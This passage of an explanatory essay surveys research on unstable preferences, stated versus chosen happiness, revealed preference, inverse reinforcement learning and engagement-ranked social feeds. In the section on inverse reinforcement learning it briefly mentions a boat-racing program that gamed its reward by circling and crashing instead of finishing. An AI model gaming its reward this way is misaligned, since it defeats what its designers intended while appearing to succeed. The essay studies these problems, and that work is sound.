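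Serious medical decisions are similar, since a patient may face a particular operation only once and know it only from a doctor's description. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form their preferences while doctors are informing them, doctors can't treat their role as just providing facts. MacLean thought doctors should deliberately help patients form those preferences without dominating them, but he offered no simple rules for this.

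### Asking the same question again

A simpler test than changing the form of a question is to ask the same question twice. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva had people choose between the same lotteries several times. Some repetitions came far apart. Others came in a row, and the researchers told participants in advance that the question would repeat, so nobody could have forgotten it or learned anything new in between. A large majority still gave different answers to at least some repeated questions, even when the repetitions came in a row. They switched mostly when neither lottery was clearly better, and some of them paid a small fee to have a coin toss decide.

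Someone who pays for a coin toss to choose between options may be unable to rank them and may prefer to hedge. Ordinary carelessness doesn't explain the payment. An observer who sees only her first choice will attribute to her a ranking she doesn't have.

Engineers face the same problem when they collect moral judgements to train AI systems, because they usually ask each person once. Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues tested this practice in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time on average. They changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer to make it.

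In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and other colleagues followed more than 400 people through three to five sessions of the same kind. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a simple model of each person's decisions in each session, and for several participants the model changed significantly over time. Models trained to predict people's answers were less accurate when those answers were less stable, and they became less accurate over time.

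These rates are much lower than they would be if people were tossing coins, so one sitting does provide information about what someone thinks. It provides the least about difficult cases, where designers most want guidance. An answer may have changed because someone clicked the wrong button, reconsidered the case carefully, or had no definite view to begin with, and the percentages don't separate these reasons. Averaging all the answers reduces the effect of mistakes, but it also averages a considered change of mind with the opinion it replaced. For a person with no definite view, the average records how often she leaned each way, so calling it her true preference would be misleading.

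### Broad values and exact trade-offs

People's broad values are more stable than these results might suggest. In 2016 Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley reported on a large sample of New Zealand adults surveyed over three years. People who cared more than others about tradition or personal success, for example, generally still did at the end. But such surveys mainly compare people with one another, and a man can remain more ambitious than his neighbours for decades without knowing how much family life he would give up for a promotion.

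Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade note that much psychological research implies that people don't have preferences in the economist's sense. They propose that people have attitudes instead, meaning likes and dislikes of varying strength. People can report these fairly consistently, but have trouble turning them into dollar amounts. In one survey they discuss, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The respondents wanted to save birds, but the number of birds hardly affected how much they offered.

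The difference between values and trade-offs also explains why the same person can seem both settled and inconsistent. The students with high and low social security numbers agreed about which wine was better, and everyone in the road safety experiment presumably wanted fewer deaths and lower costs, but their answers varied when they had to trade one good thing for another. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz's suggestion that people may have nothing to maximise in such cases, because their many goals have no common measure. Their trade-offs would then be indeterminate, but the experiments alone can't establish this, because people would also give unstable answers if they had definite trade-offs that they found hard to report.

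A questioner can still learn a lot from the woman without settling this. Suppose she gets a third offer, job C, which scores 3 for pay and 2 for company. It is worse than jobs A and B on both counts, so she should reject it whatever weight she gives to pay, and she probably would however the question is worded.

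## Do people choose what they say would make them happy?

The woman with two job offers may not know how much weight to give pay, but she can probably say which job would make her happier and which she would take. If happiness is her only final end, those two answers should match, even if she is wrong about what the jobs are like. Many economists assume that people choose whatever they think will make them happiest. They rely on this assumption when they use happiness surveys to work out what people want, for example how much money would compensate someone for living through a flood.

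### Asking both questions

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose the option they say would make them happier. Their 2,699 American respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell University, and a nationally representative telephone sample. In one scenario, respondents imagined choosing between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six. Most respondents said which job they would choose and also which would make them happier.

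The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but when they differed, they usually differed in the same direction. One scenario offered a choice between being around friends and having a higher income. Of the Denver patients, 14% expected to be happier with their friends but would have taken the money, and only 2% did the reverse. If people had just made slips at the same rate on both questions, these figures should have been about equal. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier.

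The researchers also asked students about the most important decisions in their lives and wrote scenarios based on the answers. Some of the widest gaps appeared there. These are the results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Options | Same answer to both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
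|---|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The fruit was a check on the method, since hardly anything except enjoyment depends on it, and there the answers almost always agreed.

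Asking someone both what she would choose and what would make her happier may encourage her to give different answers. When a separate group answered each question, the average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The choices were also hypothetical, but the same economists later found a similar gap when medical students ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, a decision with real consequences. Prestige, for instance, counted for more in the students' rankings than in their predictions of their happiness.

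### What else people were choosing for

To find out what else people wanted, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, fun and social status. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices within each scenario. The other eleven explained 21% on their own, and all twelve together explained 41%.

When the other aspects stayed the same, a one-point rise in predicted happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale. The rise was 0.12 points for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. These four aspects were still associated with choice after the researchers corrected for inconsistent answers, using answers from 230 students who took the survey twice.

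So happiness was by far the best single predictor of what the students would choose, but they did not choose as if it were all they wanted. The results don't show that they wanted purpose or status for its own sake. A student might want status now because she expects it to make her happier at fifty. All twelve aspects together still left most of the variation in choices unexplained.

### Happiness against everything else

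The same group then asked people to trade aspects of well-being against one another. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed about 4,600 Americans, who most valued the overall well-being of themselves and their families. The website Naked Capitalism later republished a column about this research, *Happiness and Satisfaction Are Not Everything* (Benjamin, Cunningham and colleagues, 2015), and objected in its introduction that overall well-being already includes narrower items on the list, such as health. It would be strange if people valued overall well-being less than one of its parts.

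Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, used a more precise method to compare 126 aspects. Respondents rated how much of each aspect they had, from 0 to 100, and then chose between small changes. A father might choose, for example, between two more points for his daughter's health and six more for how happy he feels, with everything else in his life staying the same. If he chooses her health, a point of it is worth more than three times as much to him as a point of his own happiness. The main estimates come from about 574,000 such choices by 896 people.

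In Benjamin and colleagues' ranking, parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. A partner's health, the health of parents and siblings, and the survival of the most important people in one's life came next. Financial security and the respondent's own health also ranked high, and social status came near the bottom. A point on the happiness and life satisfaction questions was worth only 1.6 to 2 times the average. Taken literally, this means parents would give up more than 30 points of their own happiness for one point of their children's health.

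That figure needs some caution because the changes ranged from one to eight points, so no single choice could show that one aspect was worth more than eight times another. The larger ratios depend on the statistical model. People may also have wanted to look like good parents. The researchers asked respondents which aspects someone might understate wanting, for fear of looking bad. The answers explained 15% of the variation in the estimates, but correcting for this changed the overall ranking very little. In a revised summary of the work, Benjamin and colleagues call happiness and life satisfaction important, but still place family, health and financial security above them.

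These values also apply only to small changes from where people are now. A cheerful man may want his debts paid more than he wants to be slightly more cheerful, yet still think a miserable life would be terrible. So we can't tell from the survey whether people would rather lose most of their happiness or most of their savings.

Happiness was the best predictor of choice in the 2012 study, but people valued it only modestly in the later one. The difference may reflect what people were asked. In 2012, they predicted how happy they would be with a job or a college as a whole, and those predictions could include the effects of money, friends and family. In the later study, they had to imagine feeling happier while nothing else changed.

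The later survey also shows that simple ratings can hide large differences in value. When people who had taken the original survey later rated how important each aspect was, their ratings rose with the logarithm of its estimated value. A one-standard-deviation increase in rated importance went with a value about 4.4 times as high. Someone who rates her family only a little above her career may therefore be willing to give up much of her career for her family.

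### Choosing between whole lives

In real decisions, people usually have to weigh many aspects of life at once. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story described a person's work, family, friends and death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death to estimate how people trade one against another. They also gave the pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to see whether a model trained on a vast amount of human writing would make similar trade-offs.

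Two people who saw the same pair agreed about 61% of the time, while a person and the model agreed about 66%. Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. When respondents saw a pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. The researchers assume that each person prefers one of the two lives, follows that preference with probability *p*, and otherwise picks at random. The person's two answers should then have a correlation of *p*². The actual correlation was 0.489, so under this assumption *p* is about 0.7, and people answered at random about 30% of the time.

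After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that in an average pair, 80% of people prefer one life and 20% the other. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs, and in 92% when it reasoned before answering. But as with repeated choices between lotteries, some of the noise may come from people who can't rank the two options.

GPT-5.4 was less accurate about the size of the trade-offs. When it answered immediately, its choices put about 45% more value on a long life, relative to income, than people's choices did, and about 30% less on avoiding hardship at work. Both differences could have been due to chance. When it reasoned first, its choices put more than twice as much value on a long life as people's did. Giving it a respondent's age, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results. So the model may be a fair guide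 to what most Americans would choose, but it probably can't identify which job the woman wants.

The study contains no observed behaviour, so it can't measure the gap between stated and revealed preferences. But Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that neither kind of evidence is automatically better. People may say relationships matter more than income and then take the better-paid job, or say life is priceless and not wear a seatbelt. *Living Large or Long?* (Luttmer, 2024) notes that researchers usually infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay people accept for small risks of death. This method is unreliable if dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways, or if workers can't judge the risks. The life stories avoid both problems, but the respondents didn't have to live with their choices.

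### Two meanings of utility

Economists use the word "utility" for whatever a person's choices seem to maximise, while for Bentham it was a matter of pleasure and pain. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin gave these ideas separate names. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in someone's choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, added up over every moment it lasts. They also used the term predicted utility for how good or bad a person expects the outcome to feel.

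In 1993 Kahneman and his colleagues showed that people may choose more pain over less. Volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one. Suppose the pain was 8 units per second during the first minute and 5 after that. The short trial then added up to 60 × 8 = 480 units, and the long one to 480 + 30 × 5 = 630. The researchers concluded that people had judged each trial by its worst and final moments and mostly ignored how long it lasted.

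People's choices can also be a poor guide to what they would enjoy. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky imagine a woman called Norma who has to divide some money. She would most like someone else to decide to give her all of it. If she decides herself, she feels responsible for the outcome and splits the money equally. An observer would wrongly conclude that she likes equal shares best. The economists propose using people's reports of well-being to estimate the mental states each option would produce, and their choices to learn which of those states they prefer.

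### How well do people predict their feelings?

Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues found in 1998 that assistant professors expected to be much less happy for years if their university denied them tenure. But former assistant professors who had missed tenure in the previous five years were not significantly less happy than those who had got it. In the same year, David Schkade and Kahneman found that students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, though both groups expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California. Schkade and Kahneman thought people comparing two places focus too much on obvious differences, such as the weather, and forget that most of daily life would be the same. The woman could make the same mistake about company, because her job offers have made her think about it.

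Linda Levine and her colleagues challenged some of this evidence in 2012. They argued that when researchers ask how people will feel after an event, people often take the question to be about their feelings towards that event. Researchers later ask them how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. In Levine's studies of an election and an exam, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the result and overestimated only their feelings in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people also overestimate their future feelings in studies without this flaw.

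A large forecasting error also need not lead to a wrong choice. If the woman overestimates how lonely she would be in job A and how poor she would be in job B, she may still be right about which is worse. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies in 2012 and found that people with higher forecasts generally did feel better than people with lower ones, even when the forecasts were too extreme. And people don't get used to everything. Richard Lucas showed in 2007 that life satisfaction often drops after a lasting disability and does not fully recover.

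### Why predicted happiness and choice come apart

Mistaken forecasts can't explain the gap in the 2012 study between what people said they would choose and what they said would make them happier. Suppose a student wants only to be happy and wrongly expects a practical career to be dull. She will say that following her passion would make her happier and that she would choose to follow it. She has misjudged the means to her end, but her two answers agree. Mistaken forecasts explain instead why people may be disappointed by what they choose.

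People could still be making a mistake when they choose. Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people deciding between options give too little weight to their expected feelings and too much to things that seem more rational, such as pay. This fits the preference for money in all seven scenarios. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests instead that the choices may not be mistakes, and that scientists may have misread what people want. Researchers could test this by pointing out the discrepancy and asking people which answer they want to change, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their gamblers. If most people changed their choice, that would support Hsee.

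Some of the gap comes from the word "happiness". In Denver, people's choices conflicted with their predictions 17% of the time when the question was about happiness, but only 11% when it was about satisfaction with life. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (*What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, 2021) asked people what they had in mind when they answered such questions, including which parts of life and what period of time they considered, and whether they counted their families. The answers varied with the question and between social groups, and often weren't what researchers had assumed. Kahneman came to think that people care more about being satisfied with their lives than about feeling happy from moment to moment.

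But changing the wording did not close the gap in Denver. Researchers could close it by counting anything a person chooses as part of her happiness, but then they would learn nothing about what she will choose from her statement that she wants to be happy. Rawls's inclusive end has the same drawback.

The best explanation for the remaining gaps is that people have several final ends. This explains why the gaps appear in important decisions, where more than enjoyment is at stake, and are nearly absent when people choose fruit. Parents' trade-offs are the strongest evidence, because the parents were told to assume that their own happiness would stay the same. A hedonist could reply that no parent can really imagine a healthier child without also imagining their own relief. That may have inflated the figure of 67, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

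Suppose the woman says job B would make her happier but takes job A. A questioner could ask whether she would still take job A if someone else paid her brother's university fees. If she wouldn't, she wants the extra pay for his education. The questioner could then ask whether she would want him to have that education even if it never made her happier. If she says yes, she has named a second final end, though she has not yet said how much of her own happiness she would give up for it.

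## Can a person's ends be inferred from choices alone?

Someone could find out that the woman wants her brother's education for its own sake by questioning her about his fees, but an observer who could only watch her would see just that she took job A. Economists have long used choices as evidence, and some engineers hope that machines can learn people's goals from them. Choices are attractive evidence because the person has to live with the consequences and doesn't need to put her end into words. But an observer has to assume something about how her choices relate to what she wants.

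### From purchases to a utility function

Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, and he also gave a test of whether choices are consistent. If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the second when she could afford the first. Suppose she spends $60 each weekend on dinners and cinema tickets. On the first weekend dinners cost $20 and tickets $10, and on the second the prices are reversed. If she buys three dinners on the first weekend and three tickets on the second, she fails the test. Each time she could have bought the other bundle for $30, so she seems to prefer each bundle to the other.

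In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed what an observer can conclude when a person's purchases contain no such contradictions, including longer cycles. There is then always a utility function for which every purchase was the best she could afford. To find one, the observer looks for a utility *u* for each weekend's purchases and a positive number *λ* for the value of an extra dollar that weekend. For any two weekends *i* and *j*, these must satisfy:

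*u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ × (cost of *j*'s purchases at *i*'s prices − amount spent on weekend *i*)

Suppose the woman instead buys one dinner and four tickets on the first weekend, and four dinners and one ticket on the second. Each bundle would have cost $90 on the other weekend, so the conditions are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 30*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 30*λ*₂. If both *λ*s are 1, the conditions hold whether the utilities are 0 and 20 or 20 and 0, so her purchases are consistent but don't show which bundle she preferred.

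Afriat's result assumes that the buyer would always rather have more of something. Without this assumption, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. Researchers have since extended the approach to people for whom attention takes effort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives inequalities that test whether someone's actions fit this description. These too yield a set of possible utilities, and a set of possible attention costs.

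Even a complete and unique ranking of bundles would not show which ends are final. The same utility function describes the woman whether she buys dinners because she likes the food, because she wants to see her friends, or because one of those friends might offer her a better job.

### The same act on different menus

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple, but would take it if there were also an orange, breaks the usual rules of consistency but is acting sensibly.

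In another of Sen's examples, a person would rather have tea with a distant acquaintance than go home. But if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home. He never wanted the cocaine, but he learned something about his host from the offer. Similarly, the woman might choose job A over job B, but switch to B if job A's employer also offered her a post selling loans to people who can't repay them. Sen also pointed out that a person who doesn't eat is fasting if she has food and starving if she has none, so an observer who records only that she didn't eat will miss the difference.

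Economists can make the guest's choices consistent by describing the options more carefully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" count as different options. But if every change of menu creates new options, no two choices can conflict, and the observer can't use one choice to predict another. To decide which differences matter, he needs to know something about what the guest cares about, which is what he was hoping to learn from her choices.

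Machines that learn from choices face the same difficulty. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because she was effectively unable to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the extreme case, a robot that is wrong about the available options can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

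### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) by trying to earn as much reward as possible. Designers often struggle to write a reward function that captures what they want. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game got a high score by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead watches someone who already behaves well and infers the reward function she seems to be pursuing.

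In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible, meaning that each action the person takes leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative. A reward function that gives the same amount for everything always passes this test, because it makes no action worse than any other. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions that make the person's actions beat the next best ones by a wide margin. This rule may pick the wrong one, because people may well choose options that are only slightly better than the alternatives.

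Later methods usually assume that people are more likely to choose better options, but don't always choose them. In the standard version, the odds of choosing A over B are *e* raised to the power *β*(*V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ), where the *V*s are the values of the options and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If someone chooses A 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so *β*(*V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ) is about 1. This rules out a constant reward, which would predict 50%. But the odds would be the same if A were better by 1 unit and *β* were 1, or if A were better by 2 units and *β* were 0.5. Also, most people choose a career too few times to calculate a percentage.

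Another ambiguity directly concerns final ends. Suppose the woman takes job A to pay her brother's university fees for three years. In one version, she cares only about his graduation, which is worth 9 units to her. In another, each year of fees she pays is worth 3 units in itself, but if she stops early, her disappointment cancels everything she has gained. In both versions she gets 9 units if she finishes and 0 if she stops early. After two years, for example, she can gain 9 more by finishing in the first version, while in the second she can gain 3 by finishing or lose 6 by stopping. The difference is 9 either way, so her choices to stay or leave can't show whether she wants to help him for its own sake or only as a means to his graduation.

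*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that, under the standard model, an observer can't rule out this kind of reshuffling of rewards between earlier and later stages, however much behaviour he records. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities remain for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, and when they matter. A machine that only helps the woman keep up her payments doesn't have to determine which version is true, but it would have to if a rich aunt offered to take over the fees after a year. If the woman cares only about the graduation, she could leave job A at once, but if she values helping him herself, she might refuse the offer.

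Observing people's choices in different circumstances can narrow down what their ends might be. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the circumstances vary enough, what a machine learns will carry over to new circumstances even though it hasn't fully identified the reward. But these results assume that the observer already knows how well the person chooses.

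### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how she gets from what she wants to what she does. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

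At least three explanations fit the woman's decision to take job A, with the jobs scored for pay and company as before:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Value of job A | Value of job B | What would help her next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pay (weight 0.7) | She picks the job that suits her best | 6.5 | 5.2 | Finding her a better-paid job |
| Mostly friends (weight of pay 0.3) | She lets a large salary distract her | 4.5 | 6.8 | Reminding her about her friends |
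| Nothing in particular | She accepts the first offer out of habit | – | – | Nothing |

Watching her for longer wouldn't settle the matter. If she later turned down a well-paid night shift, for example, the observer would have to revise all three explanations, but he could revise each of them to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Without other information, he still can't rule out any goal. Whatever policy a machine then follows, there is some possible goal under which it does at least half as badly as the worst mistake it could have made.

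Scientists often face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and compare a realistic account of a person with some absurd ones:

- She has no goal and simply does what she does.
- Her only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what she does.
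- She wants the opposite of that, and always picks what she wants least.

A program that contains a person's true goal and her true way of choosing can generate a full list of what she would do in every situation. The shortest description of her behaviour is therefore hardly longer than the true explanation, and the explanation "she simply does what she does" adds almost nothing to that description's length. The true explanation may well be longer than this one, because it also has to include how far each choice departs from what she wants. For example, it would have to account for why arbitrary starting numbers affected what people offered for chocolate more than what they offered for wine.

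This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They support it by arguing that people's judgements of rationality are complicated, vary between cultures and can change with the order of questions. The shortest description of the woman's behaviour may contain her goal as one step, as a defender of simplicity could argue, but nothing in that description would mark the step as her goal. The case of reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If an explanation fits someone's behaviour, so does one in which she wants the exact opposite and pursues it in exactly the opposite way. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

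The problem can arise even for sensible people. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to lose so that he feels flattered, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. These goals are opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might tell which goal she has, but they would need to know what each part of the reasoning meant, which is hard to establish for a brain.

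The same ambiguity arises in research on machines. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers the preferences of language models from how they play games. It notes that even when a player's preferences are fixed, the value of an action to that player can change with the researchers' assumptions about the player's planning and partner.

### Separating goals from mistakes

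Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely or what counts as choosing reasonably well. They say it can't get these from observation alone, but they don't conclude that inferring a person's ends is hopeless.

One approach is to build the mistakes that people typically make into the model used to infer their ends. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for temptation. Suppose a man sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A method that treats errors as random will probably conclude that he prefers doughnuts. In their model, people give too much weight to immediate pleasures, so it can also explain his behaviour as giving in to temptation. If he takes a longer route the next day to avoid the shop, that supports this explanation. But the detour is good evidence only for someone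 who already thinks that people give in to temptation and sometimes guard against it, since he might also have taken the longer route because he likes walking.

Mistakes can even be informative if the observer understands them. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), some kinds of irrationality made a person's behaviour reveal more about what she wanted. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

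Researchers can also try to learn people's typical mistakes from cases where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses such methods. For example, researchers could pay people for points in a game, record how their play differs from the best strategy, and use the results to interpret other choices. But this assumes that people make the same mistakes when choosing a career as they do when playing for points.

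Regret is another possible clue. If the woman leaves job A after a year and tells her friends that she should have taken job B, the second explanation in the table looks much more likely than the first. But regret may also mean that her ends have changed, or that job A turned out worse than anyone could have foreseen. What she tells her friends is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. The observer has to assume that people who express regret usually mean it, which is reasonable, but he can't learn it from behaviour alone.

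People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, which is the best reason for optimism. Anyone who sees a man push at a door marked "pull" will assume that he wants to go in and has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A machine could perhaps use the same assumptions. They work well for the door, where almost everyone wants the same thing. They are less helpful for the woman's choice of job, because sensible people want different amounts of pay and company, and her friends may disagree about whether she made a mistake.

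### How much harm does a wrong assumption do?

Any assumption about how people choose will be partly wrong, and a wrong assumption can lead an observer to attribute to people ends they don't have. Suppose a young man who cares only about money can take a warehouse job worth 8 units a year for ten years, or an apprenticeship worth 4 units a year for two years and 12 a year for the next eight. Over ten years, the warehouse job is worth 80 units and the apprenticeship 104. If he looks only two years ahead, he compares 16 with 8 and takes the warehouse job. An observer who assumes he planned for all ten years will wrongly conclude that something else about the warehouse job is worth at least 24 units to him.

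Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine three standard models of behaviour. One assumes that people choose perfectly, and the other two that they choose with some randomness. They argue that no realistic model will be completely accurate, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would require answering many of the main questions of psychology. They also note that the danger of getting someone's preferences wrong depends on how the result is used. A machine that only has to imitate a good driver can use a false account of what the driver wants, as long as it drives well, but a machine meant to serve someone's ends needs an accurate account.

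*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very small errors in the model of human behavior can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022) were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that small biases can be constructed with arbitrarily bad effects, but showed that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Better psychology would then lead to better inferences. The two results are compatible because the more hopeful one depends on those assumptions. It is less clear whether the assumptions hold for major life decisions. Hong and Bhatia tested their view on control tasks, some of them with human data, where researchers can check what people were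 trying to do.

More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) starts from the fact that, under any of the usual models of behaviour, more than one reward function fits a person's policy, even if the observer knows that policy exactly. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a method with the wrong model of behaviour will still produce a well-defined reward function, but possibly not the person's own.

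Most of this research also assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, which better describes the woman in her first year at job A. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a person prefers in each situation, and needs stronger assumptions about how she learns to infer more.

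### What online feeds learn from their users

Social media companies infer what huge numbers of people want from their behaviour. Many rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

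In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and enjoys the posts until it has had enough. After any post, though, the impulsive side may want one more, and the user then keeps scrolling whether or not the reflective side wants to. Let *q* be the chance after each post that the reflective side is still interested, and *p* the chance that the impulsive side wants another. If an interesting post is worth *v* on average and the time it takes is worth *W*, then a user who opens the app can expect:

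- Posts viewed: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Net benefit: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the posts have no pull on the impulsive side, so *p* is 0. The user views 5 posts on average and gets a benefit of 5. If the company makes the posts more interesting, *q* rises to 0.875, and the user views 8 posts and gets a benefit of 8. If it makes them more compulsive instead, *p* rises to 0.75, and the user also views 8 posts but gets a benefit of only 2. The company sees the same increase in viewing either way. If it keeps making posts more compulsive, viewing keeps rising until *p* reaches about 0.83, where the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the user stops opening the app.

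Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour. They also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones. Most people would probably agree, but this is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner can't avoid. Someone could instead argue that the user really enjoys the posts and only feels guilty about them afterwards.

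Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what users engaged with to what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order without being told which list each came from. Their ratings included whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

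Overall, users rated the posts that Twitter's ranking selected only slightly higher than those in a list of the most recent posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political posts lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The posts it selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). So engagement was only a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and for political posts it favoured those they said they wanted less.

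Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by the users' answers. These lists were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other political side. They contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards opponents. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so they couldn't tell whether users would have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents.

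How well behaviour matches the values people say they hold also depends on the kind of behaviour. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. On average, users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those that the site's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans' values slightly matched those the ranking promoted.

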